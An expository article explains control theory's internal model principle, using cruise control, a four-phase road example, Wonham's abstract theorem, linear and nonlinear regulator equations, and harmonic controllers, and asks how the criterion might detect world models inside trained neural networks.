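# Structural criteria for recognizing an internal model inside a trained network

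## What are exosystems, controllers and internal models?

In control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with keeping machines and processes on target, an internal model is a part of a controller whose contents change over time by the same rule as some process outside it. Control theorists have proved that, under stated conditions, a controller that does its job perfectly must contain such a part. Researchers who study artificial neural networks use similar language more loosely. They ask whether a network that has learned to continue a text or play a board game contains a "world model", roughly an internal stand-in for the process behind its data, but they have no agreed test for one. The control-theoretic criterion is a natural candidate for such a test because it concerns how a system's states follow one another, not how well the system performs. However, control theorists wrote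 it for machines that people design, not for trained networks.

### Cruise control on a hill

Cruise control is a small example that shows all the parts. Murray and Åström's *Cruise control* (2019) simulates a 1,600 kg car travelling at 20 m/s on a level road. After five seconds the road begins to tilt, and a second later the car is on a steady 4-degree climb.

Every system in this story has a *state*, which is what it carries from one moment to the next, and an *update*, the rule that changes the state. The car is the *plant*, the thing under control. Its state is its speed, and its update is a balance between engine force on one side and gravity, rolling friction and air drag on the other. The slope of the road belongs to the *exosystem*, the outside process that generates whatever the controller must deal with. An exosystem is *autonomous*: its next state depends only on its own present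 state, and nothing the car does will flatten the hill. On a long steady climb that state is a single number, the slope, and the update could hardly be simpler, since the number stays as it is. (The set speed of 20 m/s is a second constant of this sort. Exosystems generate reference signals for a plant to follow as well as disturbances for it to withstand.)

The *controller* receives the *tracking error*, here 20 m/s minus the measured speed, and sets the throttle between 0 and 1. It has no slope sensor. *Regulation* means bringing the error to its target, usually zero, and keeping it there.

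Suppose the controller adds throttle in proportion to the error. On level road the car needs a throttle of 0.17; on the hill, by the force balance in Murray and Åström's program, it needs about 0.69. If each 1 m/s of error adds 0.5 to the throttle, the car must run about 1 m/s slow for as long as the hill lasts, because without an error there would be no extra throttle. A stronger response shrinks the error but cannot remove it. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) reports that, for a simple test process, proportional gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave lasting errors of 50, 33 and 17 per cent, and that the loop becomes unstable at a gain of 8.

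The remedy is to store a running total of past error and let that contribute too. In the simulation, the throttle equals 0.5 times the present error plus 0.1 times the running total. While the car is slow the total grows and the throttle opens further. The total can stop growing only when the error is zero, and by then it supplies the whole throttle by itself. Åström and Murray turn this into a short proof, which does not require the plant to be linear: if throttle and error both settle at constant values, the total must have settled as well, and a running total of a constant non-zero error never settles. In the simulated climb the speed error stays below 1 m/s, and the car is back at 20 m/s after 20 seconds. The total has meanwhile gone from 1.7 to 6.9. (Its unit is metres, and the difference, about 5 metres, is how far the car has dropped behind one that never slowed down.)

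That stored number is the internal model. Once the error is zero, the running total stays constant, just as the slope does, so the two follow the same rule. The model contains nothing about the car. A 2,000 kg car would bring the total to 8.3 instead of 6.9, but the rule for the total would not change. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) makes the general point that control theory requires a copy of the exosystem, while knowledge of the plant helps stabilize the loop and shape its response. The model is also specific to one kind of exosystem. A running total works for constants, but for a slope that rises and falls like a sine wave, the controller would need an oscillator of the same frequency.

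### The internal model principle and its precursors

Engineers used running totals of error long before anyone proved that they had to. Francis and Wonham gave the proof in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators* (1975), where they derived "necessary structural criteria" for a large class of linear controllers. They followed it with *The internal model principle of control theory* (1976). Informally, the principle is that a controller which brings the error to zero, and still does so after small changes in the system's parameters, must feed back the error and contain a model of the exosystem's dynamics.

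Without the condition about small changes, the controller would not need a running total. An engineer who knew the car and the hill exactly could calculate the throttle of 0.69 in advance and fix it there. But a few extra passengers would make the calculation wrong, and the car would settle at the wrong speed. Only a controller that finds the throttle from the error keeps the right speed despite such changes, and it needs somewhere to store that throttle value. *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) states a version of the principle for bare sets and functions, without linear equations, which makes it the natural starting point for networks.

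The principle now has many forms, and Bin, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience*, treat it more as a template for theorems than as a single theorem. They distinguish two ways of using it. Engineers use it to build controllers. Biologists and neuroscientists study systems that nobody designed, so they use it to work out what to expect inside an organism and where to look, and anyone who examines the inside of a trained network is in the same position.

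The idea of an internal model is older than its mathematics. In *The Nature of Explanation*, the psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) proposed that thought works by using a "small-scale model" of reality carried in the head. He defined a model as a physical system with a similar "relation-structure" to the process it imitates. His example was Kelvin's tide predictor, whose pulleys and levers look nothing like the sea but combine oscillations much as the tide does.

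The "good regulator" theorem is better known outside engineering. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, consider a system and a regulator whose events jointly determine an outcome. They count regulation as successful when the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, meaning they are as predictable as possible. They prove that the simplest successful regulator always responds to a given system event with the same event of its own. If a regulator sometimes responded to the same event in two ways that led to different outcomes, shifting probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one would lower the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. All the responses used for a given event must therefore lead to the same outcome, and a designer can discard all but one.

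This theorem is much weaker than its title suggests. Conant and Ashby's "model" is only a function from the system's events to the regulator's, giving a fixed response to each event. A regulator would qualify even if the same response were best for every event. An online essay, *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that the proof does not show that any regulator reconstructs the system's variables internally. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, point to the many systems in artificial-life research that perform tasks with no apparent model, and instead prove a result about how an observer can interpret an agent that regulates. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) takes inspiration from the theorem but judges its premises highly unlikely to hold in real settings.

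Conant and Ashby's regulator also differs from Francis and Wonham's controller in what it mirrors. The regulator mirrors the system it regulates, and Conant and Ashby's function need not relate one moment to the next. Francis and Wonham's controller mirrors how the exosystem updates from one moment to the next. Their result is much more useful for determining what a network contains.

### Updating and mapping in either order

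Craik's "similar relation-structure" has an exact mathematical counterpart, the *commuting square*. For example, suppose a road repeats four stretches of equal length: uphill, level, downhill, level. These are phases 0, 1, 2 and 3. At each step, the update advances the phase by one, with 3 returning to 0. The slope alone cannot serve as the state, because a level stretch may be phase 1, which leads to a descent, or phase 3, which leads to a climb.

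Now take a dial whose single hand makes a quarter turn clockwise at each step. Map phase 0 to twelve o'clock, phase 1 to three, phase 2 to six and phase 3 to nine. Starting from phase 1, there are two routes to a dial position one step later:

- Update, then map: phase 1 becomes phase 2, which maps to six o'clock.
- Map, then update: phase 1 maps to three o'clock, and a quarter turn takes the hand to six.

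The routes agree from this phase and from the other three. The "square" is the diagram of these moves, with the road's update along the top, the dial's update along the bottom and the map down both sides. It commutes when both routes from the top left corner to the bottom right give the same answer. A map with this property is called a *homomorphism*, and in this sense the dial contains a model of the road.

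By contrast, consider a panel of four lamps, where a roadside sensor switches on a different lamp for each phase. The panel shows the phase as well as the dial does, but if someone cuts the wire from the sensor, whichever lamp is on stays on. Updating the phase and then mapping it to a lamp takes phase 1 to lamp 2, while mapping first and then leaving the panel to itself gives lamp 1. Relabelling the lamps cannot make these results agree as long as each phase has its own lamp, because the road's phase changes at each update and the disconnected panel does not.

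For the car on its steady hill, the right rule is to keep the running total constant. The 4-degree slope maps to a total of 6.9, and neither number changes, so the two routes agree. They agree only while the error is zero. During the first seconds of the climb, the error is still changing the total, so the controller is not yet running by itself.

### Inside a trained network

A neural network is a long chain of simple numerical operations with weights that a training procedure adjusts little by little until the outputs fit the data. A recurrent network, the kind closest to a controller, takes in a sequence one item at a time and carries a list of numbers, often hundreds, from each step to the next. This list is its *hidden state*. Together with the next input, it determines the next hidden state, so the network has a state and an update in the same sense as the car does. In other kinds of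 network, researchers must first choose which internal activations to treat as the hidden state.

In Murray and Åström's program, the running total is a variable called *z*, and an engineer can point to the line of code that updates it. Nobody can do this with a trained network, because nobody wrote the corresponding line. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Researchers have occasionally found single units with a clear function, such as tracking quotation marks or brackets in recurrent networks. But Barez and colleagues report that individual units often respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts.

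Even a running total that works correctly could be hard to find. A controller might need two numbers, the running total *z* and another number *w*, but store their sum in one place and their difference in another. Neither place then holds *z*, but if the controller's other formulas are adjusted to match, it behaves exactly as it would if it stored *z* and *w* separately. Training on outputs alone therefore cannot distinguish the two arrangements.

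Researchers therefore rely on indirect tools. A *probe* is a simple function, often a linear classifier, trained to read a chosen variable, such as a word's part of speech or a signal's phase, from a network's hidden state. Success on new examples shows that the hidden state contains the information in a readable form, but this evidence is correlational, and the network may not use the information. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) discusses this limitation.

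*Mutual information* is the number of bits that knowing one variable gives about another, regardless of encoding. If the four phases of the road are equally common, a hidden state that determines the phase carries two bits about it, while one that only distinguishes slopes from level stretches carries one bit.

The lamp panel does as well as the dial on both measures. Each displays the phase perfectly and carries two bits of information about it. They differ in what happens after the outside signal stops, which a reading taken at a single moment cannot show.

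Applying the commuting square to networks raises three questions. Can the criterion be stated for a system that isn't already divided into exosystem, plant and controller, and that receives new input at every step? In real networks, and not only in lamps and dials, how far does meeting the criterion differ from holding information about the outside process? Which systems would have a world model, given that a cruise control with one stored number already has an internal model of a hill?

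## When does a controller count as containing a model of what drives it?

The dial from the four-phase example stays in step with the road only if someone sets it correctly at the start. If it points to six o'clock while the road is in phase 0, it will stay half a turn out. A controller has to correct such mistakes, so it must respond to something outside itself. While it is responding, it does not follow the dial's simple rule. A claim that the controller contains a model of the road therefore has to specify which moments it covers. In Wonham's theorem, the claim covers the moments when tracking is perfect.

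Wonham (1976), in *Towards an Abstract Internal Model Principle*, first proved the theorem for abstract automata, which are machines defined only by a set of states and a rule for the next state. Huang, Isidori and colleagues (2018), in *Internal Models in Control, Biology and Neuroscience*, present an abstract version that they say applies to a large class of systems. Wonham, a co-author of that paper, restated the theorem in a short note the same year.

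### A controller for the four-phase road

Let the road's phase be a number *e* from 0 to 3, with the update e' = e + 1 mod 4. The prime marks the value one step later, and "mod 4" means that 4 counts as 0, 5 as 1 and so on. The controller's state is another number *c* from 0 to 3, which should match the phase. The controller does not receive the phase itself. It receives the error e − c, also counted mod 4, and follows the rule

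c' = c + 1 + (e − c) mod 4.

The 1 is the dial's quarter turn, and the bracket is the correction. Suppose the road is in phase 2 and c is 0. The error is 2, so the controller moves to 0 + 1 + 2 = 3, while the road moves to phase 3. The error is now zero, and from then on the controller adds 1 at each step. This example has no separate plant, because the controller's own state has to match the phase. Wonham likewise sees no need to distinguish sharply between controller and plant.

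The theorem concerns the *joint state* x, which combines the states of the exosystem, the controller and the plant. In the example, x is one of 16 pairs (e, c). The *joint update* α takes each joint state to the next. A *projection* γ extracts the controller's state, so γ(e, c) = c. The *target set* K contains the joint states that count as success, normally those with zero error. In the example, these are (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3).

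Wonham makes four assumptions. One is *internal stability*, which means, roughly, that the starting states of the controller and plant eventually stop mattering. More exactly, each exosystem state has its own joint state, and the joint update moves these joint states in the same way as the exosystem's update moves the exosystem states. From any starting point, the joint system enters this set of joint states, called A for attractor, after finitely many steps and stays there. (Wonham assumes there are finitely many joint states, which avoids some technicalities.) In the example, phase e has the joint state (e, e), which moves to (e + 1, e + 1) as it should. All 16 pairs reach A within one step because the correction removes the whole error at once.

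*Perfect regulation* means that A lies inside K, so the error stays at zero once the joint system has settled. Here A and K are the same four pairs. In general K can be larger and can include joint states whose error is zero at one step and non-zero at the next.

*Error feedback* means that, as long as the joint state is in K, the controller's next state depends only on its present state. Formally, if x and y are both in K and γ(x) = γ(y), then γ(α(x)) = γ(α(y)). In the example, the correction is zero throughout K, so c' = c + 1 there. The condition can fail outside K. In the example, the pairs (0, 1) and (2, 1) both have controller state 1, but their next controller states are 1 and 3, respectively.

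The name is confusing because the condition describes a controller that does not respond to anything outside it. *The Internal Model Principle*, an online explanation of the 1976 paper, clarifies that the controller's only input is the error, so it has nothing to respond to when the error is zero.

*Detectability* means that two different joint states in A always produce different sequences of controller states from then on, though the sequences may agree at first. In the example, (0, 0) produces 0, 1, 2, 3 and (1, 1) produces 1, 2, 3, 0, so the sequences differ from the first state.

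### From the assumptions to the copy

Under these assumptions, the controller has an update rule of its own on target. That is, there is exactly one function β on controller states such that β(γ(x)) = γ(α(x)) for every x in K. To find β(c), take any joint state in K whose controller part is c, apply the joint update and read off the new controller part. Several joint states may qualify, but error feedback guarantees that they all give the same answer. (The 1976 paper also assumes that every controller state occurs somewhere in K, since otherwise β would have gaps. *The Internal Model Principle* prefers to treat this as a decision about which controller states the theorem concerns.)

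A lies inside K, so the same equation holds on A, where the joint update mirrors the exosystem's update. The controller's rule therefore matches the exosystem's. This is the commuting square again, with β along the bottom and γ down the sides.

Wonham's last conclusion is that γ is one-to-one on A, so different exosystem states always go with different controller states. The 2018 note omits the proof, which takes only a few lines. If x and y in A have the same controller state, then by error feedback so do α(x) and α(y). These are also in A, so the same argument applies at every later step, and x and y produce identical sequences of controller states. By detectability, x = y. Since each exosystem state has its own joint state in A, the exosystem states are equal too.

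For the four-phase controller, β(c) = c + 1 mod 4, and the map takes phase 0 to controller state 0, phase 1 to state 1, and so on. If the controller's states were labeled differently, such as by the dial's hours or four voltages, the map would look less obvious, but the correspondence would be the same.

The rule β describes the controller only when it is on target. When the road was in phase 2 and the controller in state 0, β would have given 1 as the next controller state, but the controller went to 3. The theorem does not explain how a controller reaches the target. Wonham also sketches a companion result that derives error feedback instead of assuming it, provided that perfect regulation holds under a rich enough range of changes to the system's parameters.

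### Copies and quotients

The three conclusions do not use the word "model". *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) defines it separately from the theorem. Under this definition, an autonomous system M models another autonomous system X if there is a map from the states of X to the states of M that commutes with the updates and is *surjective*, meaning that every state of M corresponds to at least one state of X. The map need not be one-to-one. Virgo and colleagues say informally that the model behaves like a coarse-grained version of the thing it models.

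For example, a machine might alternate between two states, "slope" and "level". Phases 0 and 2 of the road map to "slope", and phases 1 and 3 map to "level". Every slope leads to a level stretch and every level stretch to a slope, so the square commutes, and the machine is a model of the road by this definition. It is a *quotient*, a coarser version of the road with its own update rule.

Some ways of merging states do not produce a quotient. A machine with the three states "uphill", "level" and "downhill" is more detailed than the two-state one, but it has no valid update because "level" merges phases 1 and 3, which lead to different slopes.

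In Wonham's theorem, γ is one-to-one on A, so the controller contains a full copy of the exosystem rather than only a quotient, possibly alongside other states that it no longer visits once it has settled. This result depends on the assumption of detectability. Suppose that a controller for the four-phase road had only the states "slope" and "level", and that its task required only telling them apart. Phases 0 and 2 would then produce the same controller sequence forever, so detectability would fail. Wonham remarks that the theorem does not need detectability if one replaces the exosystem with its "observable factor", which merges all states that the controller never distinguishes. The two-state controller would then contain a full copy of a two-state road. Whether a controller contains a full copy or only a quotient therefore depends partly on how finely someone describes the world outside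 it.

Both kinds of map run from the modelled system to the model. A copy can also be read backwards without loss, since controller state 3 can only mean phase 3. Read backwards, a quotient gives sets of possibilities: "level" means phase 1 or phase 3. (Baltieri and colleagues treat these sets as a simple kind of belief, which connects the principle to Bayesian inference.)

The definition also covers systems that receive inputs, as the controller does. Each system in their framework has a set of states, a set of inputs and an update that takes a state and an input to the next state. A map from X to M has one part that takes states of X to states of M, and another that uses X's input and present state to determine M's input. The square must commute as before, with M receiving the corresponding input. For M to be a model of X, the map on states must be surjective, and for each state of X, every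 possible input of M must correspond to some input of X.

In the four-phase example, the joint system of road and controller is autonomous, so formally it has a single input that never varies. The controller has four possible inputs, the errors 0 to 3. The projection from joint state to controller state satisfies the square if the map on inputs computes the error e − c from the joint state, which is why Baltieri and colleagues let that map depend on the state. But the projection is not yet a model, because the definition requires all four errors to be possible in each joint state, and only one is. On the attractor the error is always zero, so restricting the controller's inputs to that value makes the projection a model. Under this definition, only an autonomous system can model an autonomous system, which is why the theorem requires the controller to run by itself when it is on target.

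Baltieri and colleagues set aside as trivial the case where X consists of two parts that never influence each other. Each part then counts as a model of the whole, but its state carries no information about the other part. They also point out that a model in their sense is a map between two systems, and so belongs to an outside observer's description of them. The phrase "internal model" easily suggests the stronger claim that some mechanism inside the controller serves as the model.

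### How realistic are the assumptions?

Baltieri and colleagues accept the mathematics but find two of the assumptions demanding. One is that the controller runs without input while the system is on target. This assumption fails when there is noise and the target allows a margin of error, because the controller must keep reacting to the noise to stay within the margin.

The four-phase road shows how this happens. Suppose a stretch of road occasionally lasts two steps instead of one. The controller, which has already moved on, is then one phase ahead, so no controller of this kind can keep the error at exactly zero. An engineer might accept an error of one phase in either direction. Controller state 1 is then on target when the road is in phase 0, 1 or 2, and the next controller state is 1, 2 or 3 respectively. The same controller state has three different successors, so there is no function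 β.

*Seven ways to improve the internal model principle* (2025), a critique whose author also wrote the online explanation, argues that the problem also affects systems without noise. In many real control systems, the tracking error becomes small without ever reaching zero, and the controller goes on correcting itself indefinitely. The cruise control's running total, for example, keeps approaching 6.9 without reaching it, whereas Wonham's theorem requires the joint system to arrive after a finite number of steps. The critique considers a repair that counts small errors as zero and a nearly autonomous controller as autonomous. It expresses doubt that this would work for every system, because the neglected errors could build up in a chaotic one. For a stable loop like the cruise control, the repair seems reasonable, but the square then commutes only approximately, and someone has to decide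 how large a mismatch is acceptable.

The other demanding assumption is that once the full system has settled onto its attractor, each state of the exosystem goes with exactly one state of the full system. Wonham includes this in internal stability. Baltieri and colleagues, who call the exosystem the environment, list it separately. They call it strong and find it hard to motivate in practice.

The theorem in its original form no longer applies after a very small change to the four-phase controller. Suppose the controller also has a switch that is either on or off, never moves and has no effect on anything. The controller still tracks the road perfectly and plainly contains the same counter as before, but the joint system now settles into eight states instead of four, because each phase can occur with the switch on or off. Two controller states now go with each phase, so the controller state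 is no longer a function of the phase. The phase is still a function of the controller state, since it can be read from c regardless of the switch, and this map makes the road a quotient of the controller. A network with hundreds of numbers in its hidden state could easily contain many such switches.

Baltieri and colleagues show that part of the result holds without this assumption. If the joint system settles in the target set and the controller runs by itself there, the controller is a model of the whole settled system, meaning the exosystem, the plant and the controller together. They regard this as the stronger theorem because it assumes less, and they recover Wonham's form by adding the state-for-state match. Under the weaker assumptions, however, part of what the controller models is itself (in the example, its own switch), and because quotients count as models, a controller that settles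 into a single unchanging state would qualify as a model of anything. Their theorem therefore cannot establish that a controller contains the exosystem's dynamics without either the state-for-state match and detectability, or a direct examination of the controller's states.

Virgo and colleagues identify a further restriction in Baltieri and colleagues' own framework, where the controller's input is the complete state of the plant. This makes the result difficult to apply to embodied agents, such as animals and robots, which sense only part of their surroundings.

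### Theorem or definition?

If γ is one-to-one on the attractor, the rest of the theorem follows almost immediately. Each controller state that occurs there corresponds to exactly one joint state, so we can define the controller's update by applying the joint update to that state and reading off the new controller state. The square then commutes by construction. Any one-to-one relabelling of a system's states inherits the system's dynamics in the same way.

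The assumptions are also very close to the conclusion. Suppose γ is one-to-one on A. Then two joint states in A with the same controller state are identical, so they have the same successor, and error feedback holds on A. Two different joint states in A have controller sequences that differ in the first term, which is more than detectability requires. On the attractor, then, error feedback and detectability together are equivalent to γ being one-to-one.

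A reader of *The Internal Model Principle* suggested in the comments that the theorem assumes its own conclusion. The author replied that this was about right. According to the author, Wonham adds the claim that real controllers naturally meet the assumptions when they do their job.

That claim has some force in engineering, where an engineer can often confirm error feedback from the wiring diagram by checking that the error is the only signal that enters the controller. The engineer can then use the theorem to infer a fact about the controller's states from its wiring and performance, without examining the states themselves. A trained network usually has no such diagram, so researchers would have to test directly whether it meets the definition of an internal model. By that definition, a system contains an internal model of a process if some map from the states of the process to the system's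 own states is one-to-one and commutes with the updates. *Seven ways to improve the internal model principle* warns that conditions of this kind are so weak that systems with no effect on each other can meet them.

The definition also needs one piece of information that Wonham's sets and functions don't provide. In the four-phase controller's rule, c' = c + 1 + (e − c), the two c's cancel, leaving c' = e + 1. The joint update therefore takes (e, c) to (e + 1, e + 1), whatever c was. The lamp panel, whose sensor lights the lamp for whichever phase the road is in, has the same joint update. So every condition that Wonham states in terms of α, γ and K holds for the panel if it holds for the controller, even though the panel stops following the road when someone cuts the wire.

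The formal version of error feedback compares only joint states that are on target, where each lamp occurs with a single phase, so it does not exclude the panel. Baltieri and colleagues' version is stricter because it keeps inputs separate from states and requires the controller's next state to be the same for *every* input that occurs on the attractor. The four-phase controller meets this requirement because the only input it receives there is an error of zero. The panel fails it because it still receives four different sensor readings, and the next lamp depends on the reading, regardless of which lamp is on now. Telling the two systems apart therefore requires knowing what inputs each receives and how each would continue if its input stayed fixed.

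## What does the criterion require of linear and smooth systems?

The equations of a linear controller contain the information that Wonham's version for sets and functions lacks, because they separate what the controller's state does by itself from what its input does to it. If z is the list of numbers in the controller's state and e is the tracking error, then

dz/dt = Gz + Be.

Here dz/dt is the rate at which z changes, and G and B are fixed matrices. When the error is zero, dz/dt = Gz, so G determines how the controller evolves on its own. A linear exosystem with state w has no input and follows dw/dt = Sw.

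### The invariant-subspace form

Once the whole loop has settled, the controller's state is a linear function of the exosystem's state, z = Tw for some matrix T. We can then work out the rate of change of z in two ways. Since z = Tw, it changes at the rate T(dw/dt), which is TSw. Since the error is zero, it also changes at the rate Gz, which is GTw. These must agree for every w, so

TS = GT.

The equation TS = GT is the commuting square again, with S along the top, G along the bottom and T down both sides. *Data-Driven Output Regulation via Internal Model Principle* (Lin and Huang, 2024) gives a steady-state equation with one more term, which vanishes when the error is zero, leaving TS = GT.

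The controller states of the form Tw make up a subspace, the *image* of T. Applying G to such a state gives GTw = T(Sw), which is also in the image. The image is therefore an *invariant subspace*, so a controller state in it stays in it while the error is zero. G acts on the image as S acts on the exosystem, apart from whatever T sends to zero. The controller contains a full copy of the exosystem if T is one-to-one, and a quotient of it if T sends some non-zero exosystem states to zero.

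The equation also holds for T = 0, whatever S and G are, so it cannot be the whole criterion. The controller must also produce a control signal u = Kz, which equals KTw on target. T = 0 would make this signal zero for every exosystem state, but a car needs a different throttle on a hill than on the level. More generally, T can merge two exosystem states only if they require the same control signal from then on. Cruise control merges some states because its exosystem has two constants, the slope and the set speed, while its running total is a single number. A gentler slope at a higher speed can need the same throttle as a steeper slope at a lower one.

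The equation has a consequence that is easy to check. A number λ is an *eigenvalue* of S if there is a non-zero state v with Sv = λv, so that S only rescales v. If T does not send v to zero, then G(Tv) = T(Sv) = λ(Tv), and λ is an eigenvalue of G as well. Two cases cover most of engineering practice:

- For constant signals, S has the eigenvalue 0, so G must have it too. Some combination of the controller's numbers is then an *integrator*, a running total of the error like the one in the cruise control.
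- For a sinusoid of frequency ω, the exosystem needs two numbers, with dw₁/dt = ωw₂ and dw₂/dt = −ωw₁. Its eigenvalues are iω and −iω, so G must have this pair. The controller then contains an oscillator that keeps swinging at frequency ω when the error is zero.

For systems that move in steps, S and G give the next state instead of a rate of change, and a constant corresponds to the eigenvalue 1. If uphill counts as 1 and downhill as −1, the slope of the four-phase road cycles through 1, 0, −1, 0. This sequence can be generated by two numbers that rotate together by a quarter turn at each step, like the coordinates of the tip of the dial's hand. The eigenvalues of a quarter turn are i and −i. The lamp panel with its wire cut never changes state, so its only eigenvalue is 1.

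Eigenvalues seem especially useful for trained networks because they do not depend on how a system stores its numbers. For example, storing the sum and difference of two quantities instead of the quantities themselves changes G but not its eigenvalues.

### Several errors, several copies

Francis and Wonham wrote of a "suitably reduplicated model" because a controller with several errors to remove needs more than one copy of the model. Suppose a drone must hold its height and heading in a wind of constant strength. The exosystem is a single number, the strength of the wind. If the drone's properties never change, each wind strength calls for a certain lift and a certain turning force, always in the same ratio, so one stored number multiplied by two fixed factors could supply both. But if the drone's load shifts, the ratio changes, and a single stored number can no longer bring both errors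 to zero. Two running totals, one for each error, can do so because each settles at whatever value is needed.

The *p-copy condition* generalizes this to p regulated outputs. In Lin and Huang's definition, the controller contains p identical blocks, each receiving one of the errors. Each block must generate every kind of motion the exosystem has, but only once. (Formally, each block's characteristic polynomial is the minimal polynomial of S, the simplest polynomial that gives zero when S is substituted into it.) An exosystem with two separate constants therefore requires only one integrator per error, which is why the cruise control needs only one running total. If S has no such repetition, an exosystem with q numbers requires pq numbers in the controller. For example, a drone with two errors would need six numbers to handle a steady wind and a gust of one known frequency.

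Hämäläinen and Pohjolainen (2016), in *The Structure of Robust Controllers for Distributed Parameter Systems*, prove that fewer copies are not enough. For each eigenvalue of the exosystem, they consider the controller states that G multiplies by that eigenvalue. These are the motions the controller can sustain at that frequency without any error. Under their conditions, passing these states through the plant gives every combination of the p outputs exactly once, so the states form a p-dimensional space. They also show that a robust controller splits into one part that holds the copies and another that stabilizes the loop, so a controller can have many eigenvalues unrelated to the exosystem.

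The number of copies depends on the task and the changes the controller must withstand, not on how complex the outside process is. In *The Internal Model Principle for Systems with Unbounded Control and Observation*, Paunonen and Pohjolainen (2014) prove that a stabilizing controller is robust if and only if it contains the p copies, but they also cite earlier work in which robustness to a smaller class of changes did not require a full internal model. The equation TS = GT alone cannot reveal the extra copies. In the drone's case, T turns one number, the wind, into two running totals. These totals move along a single line as long as the drone stays the same, and they use the second dimension when the load shifts.

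### Regulator equations and immersion

A linear plant cannot create new frequencies, so the control signal it needs contains only frequencies that the exosystem already has. A nonlinear plant may need a control signal with other frequencies. In *Output regulation of nonlinear systems*, Isidori and Byrnes (1990) showed that, for smooth systems under standard assumptions, regulation is possible if and only if a certain nonlinear partial differential equation has a solution.

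Let the exosystem follow dw/dt = s(w), let the plant follow dx/dt = f(w, x, u), and let the error be h(w, x). The *regulator equations* ask for two functions, π and c, such that

(∂π/∂w) s(w) = f(w, π(w), c(w)) and h(w, π(w)) = 0.

The function π gives the plant state for each exosystem state when tracking is perfect, and c gives the control signal that keeps the plant there. The left side of the first equation is the rate at which π(w) changes as the exosystem moves. The right side is the rate at which the plant moves if it is in state π(w) and receives the control c(w). The two rates must be equal, so the equation is a commuting square between exosystem and plant. The second equation requires the error to stay at zero throughout. For the cruise control, π is 20 m/s on every slope, so its rate of change is zero and the first equation reduces to a balance of forces. The function c gives the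 throttle that achieves this balance on each slope.

These equations concern only the exosystem and the plant. The controller does not know w, so it needs a source for the signal c(w) inside itself. Suppose that on target its state ξ follows dξ/dt = φ(ξ) and it outputs γ(ξ). An *immersion* is a map τ from exosystem states to such states ξ with

(∂τ/∂w) s(w) = φ(τ(w)) and c(w) = γ(τ(w)).

The first condition is again a commuting square, and the second requires the output to be the right control signal. If τ, φ and γ are the matrices T, G and K, the first condition becomes TS = GT. An immersion may merge exosystem states, despite its name.

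*Minimal order controllers for output regulation of nonlinear systems* (Natarajan and Weiss, 2019) states the resulting theorem for small signals. A controller exists if and only if the regulator equations have a solution and there is an immersion into a system that meets two conditions when joined to the plant. Feedback must be able to stabilize the linear approximation of the combined system, and any motion in that approximation that does not die out by itself must show up in the error.

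The controller must therefore contain a generator for the control signal. Bin and colleagues describe this generator as an internal model of the input needed to hold the error at zero, not of the exosystem itself. If an outside oscillation never disturbs the error, c does not depend on it and the controller needs no model of it.

### The square of a sinusoid

Suppose an alternating current of frequency ω runs through a wire, and a cooler has to keep the wire's temperature exactly constant. The exosystem is the oscillator from above with states w₁ and w₂, and w₁ is the current. The wire heats at a rate proportional to the square of the current, so if we ignore other heat losses and choose suitable units, the required cooling is c(w) = w₁².

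The square of a sinusoid is a constant plus a sinusoid of twice the frequency: sin²(ωt) = ½ − ½cos(2ωt). With mains current at 50 cycles per second, the heating rises and falls 100 times per second around a steady average. An immersion that generates this signal uses three numbers:

- ξ₁ = (w₁² + w₂²)/2, which never changes
- ξ₂ = (w₁² − w₂²)/2, which changes at the rate 2ωξ₃
- ξ₃ = w₁w₂, which changes at the rate −2ωξ₂

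The cooler's output is ξ₁ + ξ₂, which equals w₁². The three numbers evolve by a linear rule that does not involve w₁ or w₂. The rule combines an integrator and an oscillator of frequency 2ω, so its eigenvalues are 0, 2iω and −2iω.

None of these is an eigenvalue of the exosystem, which has only iω and −iω. An engineer who searched the cooler for the exosystem's eigenvalues would wrongly conclude that it had no internal model. Solving TS = GT would not help either, because S and G have no eigenvalue in common and the only solution is therefore T = 0. The map τ that works is quadratic. It sends each state w and its opposite −w to the same value, since equal currents in opposite directions heat the wire equally. Researchers who measure eigenvalues in trained recurrent networks could miss an internal model in the same way, since nobody knows in advance which signal the network has to generate.

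The four-phase road is a small example of this. If climbs and descents require the same action, a controller needs only the squares of the slopes 1, 0, −1, 0, which are 1, 0, 1, 0. A two-state machine that alternates between "slope" and "level" generates this sequence. Its eigenvalues are 1 and −1, while the dial's are i and −i.

A controller could instead contain an oscillator of frequency ω and square its output. The identity map is then an immersion, and the controller has the exosystem's eigenvalues. Natarajan and Weiss's theorem excludes this design for small signals. The graph of the square is flat at zero, so to a linear approximation the oscillator and its mistakes have no effect on the error. They give an example with exosystem eigenvalues i and −i in which no controller with a two-number state works, but an immersion with three numbers does. Their theorem does not rule out the squared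 oscillator for larger signals, or for a network that receives more than an error. An internal model therefore does not need the exosystem's eigenvalues, but it may have them even when the signal can be produced without them.

### Harmonics and their limits

The wire is a simple case of a general pattern. *Data-driven design of steady-state feedforward inputs for nonlinear systems under partial measurement* (2026) explains that when the required signal is a polynomial in the exosystem's state, it contains finitely many harmonics, and engineers can systematically construct a finite internal model. Which harmonics appear depends on the plant, so in the smooth case the internal model can carry information about it. The cooler, for example, needs the frequency 2ω only because of how currents heat wires, whereas the cruise control's running total would follow the same rule in any car.

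Engineers often include more than the minimum. For each of the p errors, the design in *Data-driven harmonic output regulation of a class of nonlinear systems* (2024) has an integrator and a chosen number ℓ of oscillators, at the base frequency and its multiples, for a total of p(2ℓ + 1) state variables. A cooler built this way would also have the eigenvalues iω and −iω, but the oscillator at frequency ω would stand still when the cooler is on target, because the required signal has no component at that frequency.

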